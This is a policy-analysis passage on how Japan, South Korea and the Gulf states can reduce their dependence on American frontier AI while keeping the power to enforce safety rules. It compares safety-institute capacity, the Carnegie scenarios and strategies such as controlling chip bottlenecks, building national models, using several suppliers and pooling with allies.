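The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 has since provided 8.8 billion yen (about $55 million), 23 times as much as before, partly for work on robots and AI agents. Takaichi has asked for the institute to have 200 staff, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Under the roadmap, the institute would test new products from companies that have signed memoranda and assess whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

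Japan's AI Safety Institute may find hiring harder than funding. Its annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), says that limits on public-sector pay make it difficult to recruit AI specialists, who are scarce everywhere. The institute also answers to so many ministries and research bodies that it struggles to react quickly. It has no power to impose fines or approve products. If it found a dangerous flaw in a foreign model, it could only report the flaw to ministries, which can only give advice under the current Act.

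Comparable figures for the Korean institute are harder to find. Its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said in October 2025 that a sharp increase in funding for 2026 would pay for more testing (Yoo 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Some of its publications involve no testing, such as a May 2026 forecast, based on news coverage, of how the debate on AI safety would develop.

The Japanese and Korean institutes both belong to an international network that has published joint testing exercises, including one in 2025 that tried to improve methods for testing models in different languages. The exercises help testers agree on what to measure, and are meant to improve methods, not to decide whether a company's next model is safe to release. The two institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Neither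 institute is known to have published a pre-release test of a frontier model.

The network has ten members: the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan (Japan AI Safety Institute (2026)). Neither Gulf state belongs to it, and neither appears to have a government body that tests frontier models. Saudi Arabia has a centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh, and G42 and Microsoft have backed a foundation for responsible AI in Abu Dhabi. Such organisations could develop testing skills, but G42 should not check OpenAI, because OpenAI is its main tenant.

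### What more staff or a stronger law would not change

The Japanese institute needs no one's permission to test open-weight models, so a larger budget for engineers and chips would let it do so. Better laws would fix more of these problems. Japan could give officials the power to demand answers about sexual deepfakes, and South Korea could raise its maximum fine to the level in its privacy law.

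A government can gain access to unreleased models through its power over the labs or its capacity to test their models. The American testing centre had about 30 staff in 2024 by the Cabinet Office's figures, roughly as many as Japan's institute, yet it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Labs take it seriously because the American government can stop them from exporting. Britain has no such power over American labs, but it built an institute of about 200 people and obtained privileged access to leading models. Japan and South Korea could therefore probably get more access by becoming more useful testers.

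Even Britain's early access to test new US AI models depends on American policy. In October 2026 its AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep this access, after reports that the White House had restricted it (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). US restrictions can therefore prevent a lab from giving a foreign institute the access it agreed to.

Kim told MLex that the US restrictions on Mythos, ordered in June, had unsettled the AI safety institutes, and that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar steps (Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). No agreement with Anthropic could have given them that warning, because the company received the order only hours before it switched the models off.

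## Strategies proposed for reducing dependence

Analysts have proposed five main ways for middle powers to depend less on American AI: control a bottleneck in the supply chain, build national models, adopt foreign models quickly, buy from several suppliers, or pool resources with other middle powers. Most of these aim for security of supply, meaning a country would still have working AI if one supplier cut it off.

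A secure supply of AI does not guarantee that a government can enforce safety rules. If a ministry runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, nobody else can switch the model off. But if the model helps someone plan an attack, the ministry may have no company it can fine. Debates about sovereign AI rarely centre on large-scale safety risks, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo from a June 2026 workshop that Stanford ran with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

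### Carnegie's four scenarios

The best strategy depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at Carnegie describe four scenarios in an October 2026 analysis, based on whether the best models improve quickly or slowly and whether their lead over open-weight or other cheap alternatives is large or small.

In the scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast because more compute keeps producing big gains. The gap is large because labs prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and because US export controls preserve the American lead in chips. The US government then has the means and the motive to ration the best models, and the June 2026 order was an early example. If distillation kept working, the gap would shrink and rationing would achieve much less.

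The table sets out all four scenarios, with the strategy likely to pay best in each.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Strategy likely to pay best | Best placed of the four countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs | South Korea, then Japan |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among the countries that get the best models | Japan and the UAE |
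| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise the economy around AI before competitors do | UAE |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Apply cheap models well in existing industries | Japan and South Korea |

South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chipmaking equipment and materials would matter most in Chokepoint World. The UAE would be weaker there than its data centres suggest, because a lab can find money and electricity elsewhere. Countries with good relations with Washington would benefit under Tiered Access. Japan has already obtained a restricted model with the US Treasury's help, and the UAE has unusually favourable terms for chips.

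If AI models improved quickly and nearly everyone could get models close to the best, the countries quickest to change how they work would have the advantage. In Abu Dhabi, a few people can order ministries and state companies to reorganise, whereas Japan has been slow to adopt AI. Slower progress would give Japanese and Korean manufacturers time to catch up. Saudi Arabia is not the best placed country in any scenario, but its weak position under US export rules would matter least in the Adopt for Advantage scenario, because it could run good open-weight models on the chips it has.

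The present doesn't fit one scenario, because the gap between mid-tier models and the best ones depends on the task. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, estimates that mid-tier models have 90% of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost. That is enough for summarising letters, but small differences compound on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without error about 60% of the time. At 98%, the figure falls to about 36%. Cyber defence is closer to Chokepoint World, because attackers also use the best models they can get.

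Allies' access to the best American models depends on policy as well as technology. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that the superpowers disagree internally about what winning the AI race would mean. An American government that mainly wanted export revenue might sell its best models to allies even if it had a large lead.

### Holding a bottleneck

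The Carnegie paper argues that controlling a supply-chain bottleneck is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers' standing. Chatham House recommends a similar strategy, which it calls specialisation, and suggests focusing on advanced hardware components or specialised chipmaking.

Gaining control of a supply-chain bottleneck takes a long time. Taiwan's current strength dates to investments in the early 1980s, according to Carnegie. South Korea already controls a bottleneck, but its planned chip and data-centre projects would still cost $2.73 trillion by the higher of two published totals. Saudi Arabia could not buy a comparable position by 2030.

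The Stanford memo warns that supply-chain leverage may work only once. If Seoul withheld memory chips in a dispute, buyers would look for other suppliers, and Seoul's next threat would be weaker. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using supply-chain positions to apply pressure at all, because this would invite confrontation.

Controlling a supply bottleneck can protect a country without an explicit threat. American officials know, for example, that a break with South Korea would endanger American labs' supply of memory chips. But this implicit leverage does little for safety, because a government that wants to test a model before release has to ask the lab for access and be willing to penalize it for refusing.

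### Building national models

Japan and South Korea are funding their own AI models. According to Brookings, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a Japanese venture that is developing models for robots and industry. Its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips would have the computing power of at least 137,500 H100s, about 8% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At 40% of its top speed, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Noetra expects to have its robotics model around fiscal 2030.

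Leicht argues in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that catching up is unrealistic for most middle powers because they lack the energy, compute, talent and venture capital. Brookings adds that a government could spend heavily to reproduce what its companies can already download at very little cost, since near-frontier Chinese models are open-weight.

Noetra partly avoids these problems by drawing on Japan's industrial data, and its partners could train a shared model without moving raw data out of their plants. Korea's results are better than its budget would suggest. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

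Japan could easily regulate a national model, since its developers and training records would be in the country, but this would give inspectors no more power over ChatGPT, which many more people use. Building the model may help safety more by producing engineers who know how to test large models. Japan's AI safety institute struggles to hire such people.

### Adopting foreign models quickly

Leicht and Ball make the best-known case for adopting frontier AI instead of building it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI creates value in combination with things such as workers, factories and customers, most of which are outside the United States. Middle powers could therefore capture a large share of the gains if they keep their access to frontier AI. Forethought thinks adoption itself helps them keep it, because a lab with many paying customers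 in a country loses more by cutting that country off. It also suggests that middle powers host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access.

Licences are cheap compared with the other strategies. Access for the 180,000 officials on Japan's government AI platform would cost about $65 million a year at $30 per person per month. Retraining staff and connecting old computer systems would cost more than the licences.

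In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) argues that in Europe this approach deepens the dependence it is meant to manage, because it asks governments to offer American firms permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in return for access. Forethought would answer that the dependence becomes mutual. The June order weakens that answer, because the US government made the decision and Anthropic's lost sales could not prevent it. Lost sales give a lab a reason to lobby for its foreign customers, but the lab cannot serve them if the government forbids it.

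Fast adoption probably weakens safety enforcement, because it makes suspending a model more disruptive. A government can best compensate for this before it signs a contract, while the lab still wants the deal. It can then make incident reports and notice of major model changes a condition of purchase, without passing a law. These terms would bind the lab only in its dealings with that government, and only until the contract ends.

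### Buying from several suppliers

A hospital could use a cheap open-weight model on its own servers for routine letters and an American model for difficult diagnoses, with software that lets it replace either. Tony Blair Institute researchers see open models and tools as one of the few sources of leverage for countries that do not own frontier models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers choosing models on practical grounds of affordability, access and agency.

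Many buyers may do the same. *AI Market to Split Between Premium and Low-Cost Models* (2026) reports a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that Chinese companies could take 35–40% of the world AI market. Bernstein expects price and availability to decide sales once models are good enough for a given use.

Leicht thinks it is risky to count on open models. Their developers may find it harder to keep up with the leading companies as methods mature, governments may stop companies from publishing their strongest models, and newer techniques need a lot of compute every time someone uses the model. Brookings expects security concerns to lead regulators and insurers to reject Chinese control systems in critical processes, whatever their price. The UAE has less room than the others to rely on Chinese suppliers, because its access to American chips depends on limiting its ties to them.

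A fallback model does not need to match the frontier, however. It only has to keep essential services running until access returns.

Several models can still depend on one chip supplier. Joshi cites a finding that Nvidia supplied the processors for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects tracked worldwide by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Joshi concludes from the cases of India and the UAE that sovereignty comes in degrees and that countries can manage their dependence without ending it, as India does by applying its own rules to an Emirati-funded supercomputer.

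Testing substitutes in advance probably helps enforcement more than the other strategies a country can pursue alone. If South Korean companies had already tested a substitute for Claude, the government could threaten to suspend Claude without threatening to stop their work, and Anthropic would know this. The benefit applies only to commercial services, because a regulator cannot recall an open-weight model and users can remove its safeguards.

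### Building together

Leicht objects to national models mainly because single countries lack the scale, a problem allies could overcome together. In an interview Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Leicht proposed that a group of allied democracies build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the combined output of the G7 countries other than the United States. This yearly amount is less than a fifth of the $700 billion or more that Brookings says five American companies may spend in 2026.

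Brookings favours a narrower plan it calls "modular sovereignty", in which Japan, South Korea and Europe would share large training runs, compute and testing, and build their own products on top. They would concentrate on industrial uses where buyers care who operates the system and under which country's law. Even this would take several hundred billion dollars, but existing European and national funds can plausibly provide only tens of billions.

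Governments could cover part of the difference through purchases they already make. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% of that would be €20 billion, twice the maximum public funding in the EU's current tender for large AI data centres. Brookings compares this to the early orders for Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and customers with binding contracts. Gaia-X, a European project to create a shared cloud and data system, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

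Politics may be a bigger obstacle than money. EU states compete over who will host the computers, and Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology transfer. Washington could respond with new conditions on chip licences, and the project would need American chips for years. Brookings suggests that a few governments and companies start by funding a joint project around Noetra.

CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* also warns that middle powers might never catch up if development keeps requiring enormous compute and AI begins to improve itself. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* reaches a similar conclusion, assuming that the best AI would also produce the fastest improvements. Under these conditions, a joint project that took four years to match today's models would be further behind than when it began. Leicht replies that countries without a frontier model would fall behind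 anyway and have little to bargain with.

A joint model would give member governments authority over at least one frontier model. It would also create a conflict of interest, because they would lose money on their $500 billion investment if their regulators delayed the model's release. They could reduce this conflict by agreeing from the start that an independent body will test every model.

Joint rules would cost far less than a joint model and would constrain foreign labs more. Brookings dismisses regulation without independent capability as "dependence management", but acknowledges that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. A lab could leave South Korea to avoid a reporting requirement, but it would find it much harder to leave South Korea, Japan and the EU together, because their combined economies are nearly as large as America's.

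Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers on AI, and its *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers do better together. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) supports a charter between Canada and the EU that would include AI governance. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column, *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), is more sceptical. It argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. His objection applies more to building a joint frontier model than to a common incident report, which needs no new chips.

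### Gulf money and European customers

The Gulf states are already pooling resources with Europe in data centres, though not in models. *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, explains that Saudi Arabia and the UAE need customers, but American rules limit whom they can serve. European AI companies raise fewer worries about Chinese access, and they want capital and an alternative to American cloud providers. The Iran war has given the Gulf states another reason to own data centres abroad.

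In June 2026 Abu Dhabi's MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the French AI company Mistral announced plans to expand a group of French data centres to as much as 3 gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. At Stargate UAE's estimated cost per gigawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion. In September the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package in Germany that includes about 1 gigawatt of data centres.

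These deals spread the Gulf's physical risk and may bring in rent from outside the region. They do much less to reduce dependence on the United States, because Nvidia is a partner in the French venture and American licences would still govern chips in the Gulf.

The EU's documentation rules might indirectly help an Emirati or Saudi regulator. A European developer that rents compute in Abu Dhabi and sells its model in Europe already has to document the model for EU regulators. The Emirati authorities could ask for the same documents in the lease, which would be cheaper for the tenant than complying with a separate set of rules.

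### Supply and enforcement compared

| Strategy | Effect on security of supply | Effect on power to enforce safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a bottleneck | Strong, while the bottleneck lasts | Small, unless the government openly trades on it |
| Build national models | Moderate; the chips are still foreign | Strong over the national model, none over foreign ones |
| Adopt foreign models quickly | Weak against an order from Washington | Negative, unless contracts include safety terms |
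| Buy from several suppliers | Good for ordinary work, weaker for cyber defence | Positive, because suspending one supplier costs less |
| Pool money for a joint model | Potentially strong, but years away | Strong over the joint model, with a conflict of interest |
| Pool rules and testing | None | Positive, because leaving would cost a lab more |

Governments can combine these strategies. Chatham House advises them to choose deliberately where to specialise, where to depend on others and when to cooperate. South Korea could keep its memory-chip business, require a second model in essential services and share incident reports with Japan without waiting for a Korean frontier model.

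### Whether companies now set the terms

If Newman is right that private firms already set many of the terms, all of these strategies are mistaken in treating states as the main actors. Governments increasingly depend on companies for work that national agencies once did. Anthropic, for example, said in September 2026 that it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude to target US Navy warships.

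The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no binding rules on frontier models, so a lab's own policies largely determine what its model will refuse to do there. If either government wants stricter safeguards, it has to negotiate with the company or write a law.

But labs obey states that can punish them, as Anthropic did in June. The US government has far more power over an American lab than any middle power does, but even Indonesia, which has no frontier lab, used a block on Grok to get X to promise stronger safeguards.
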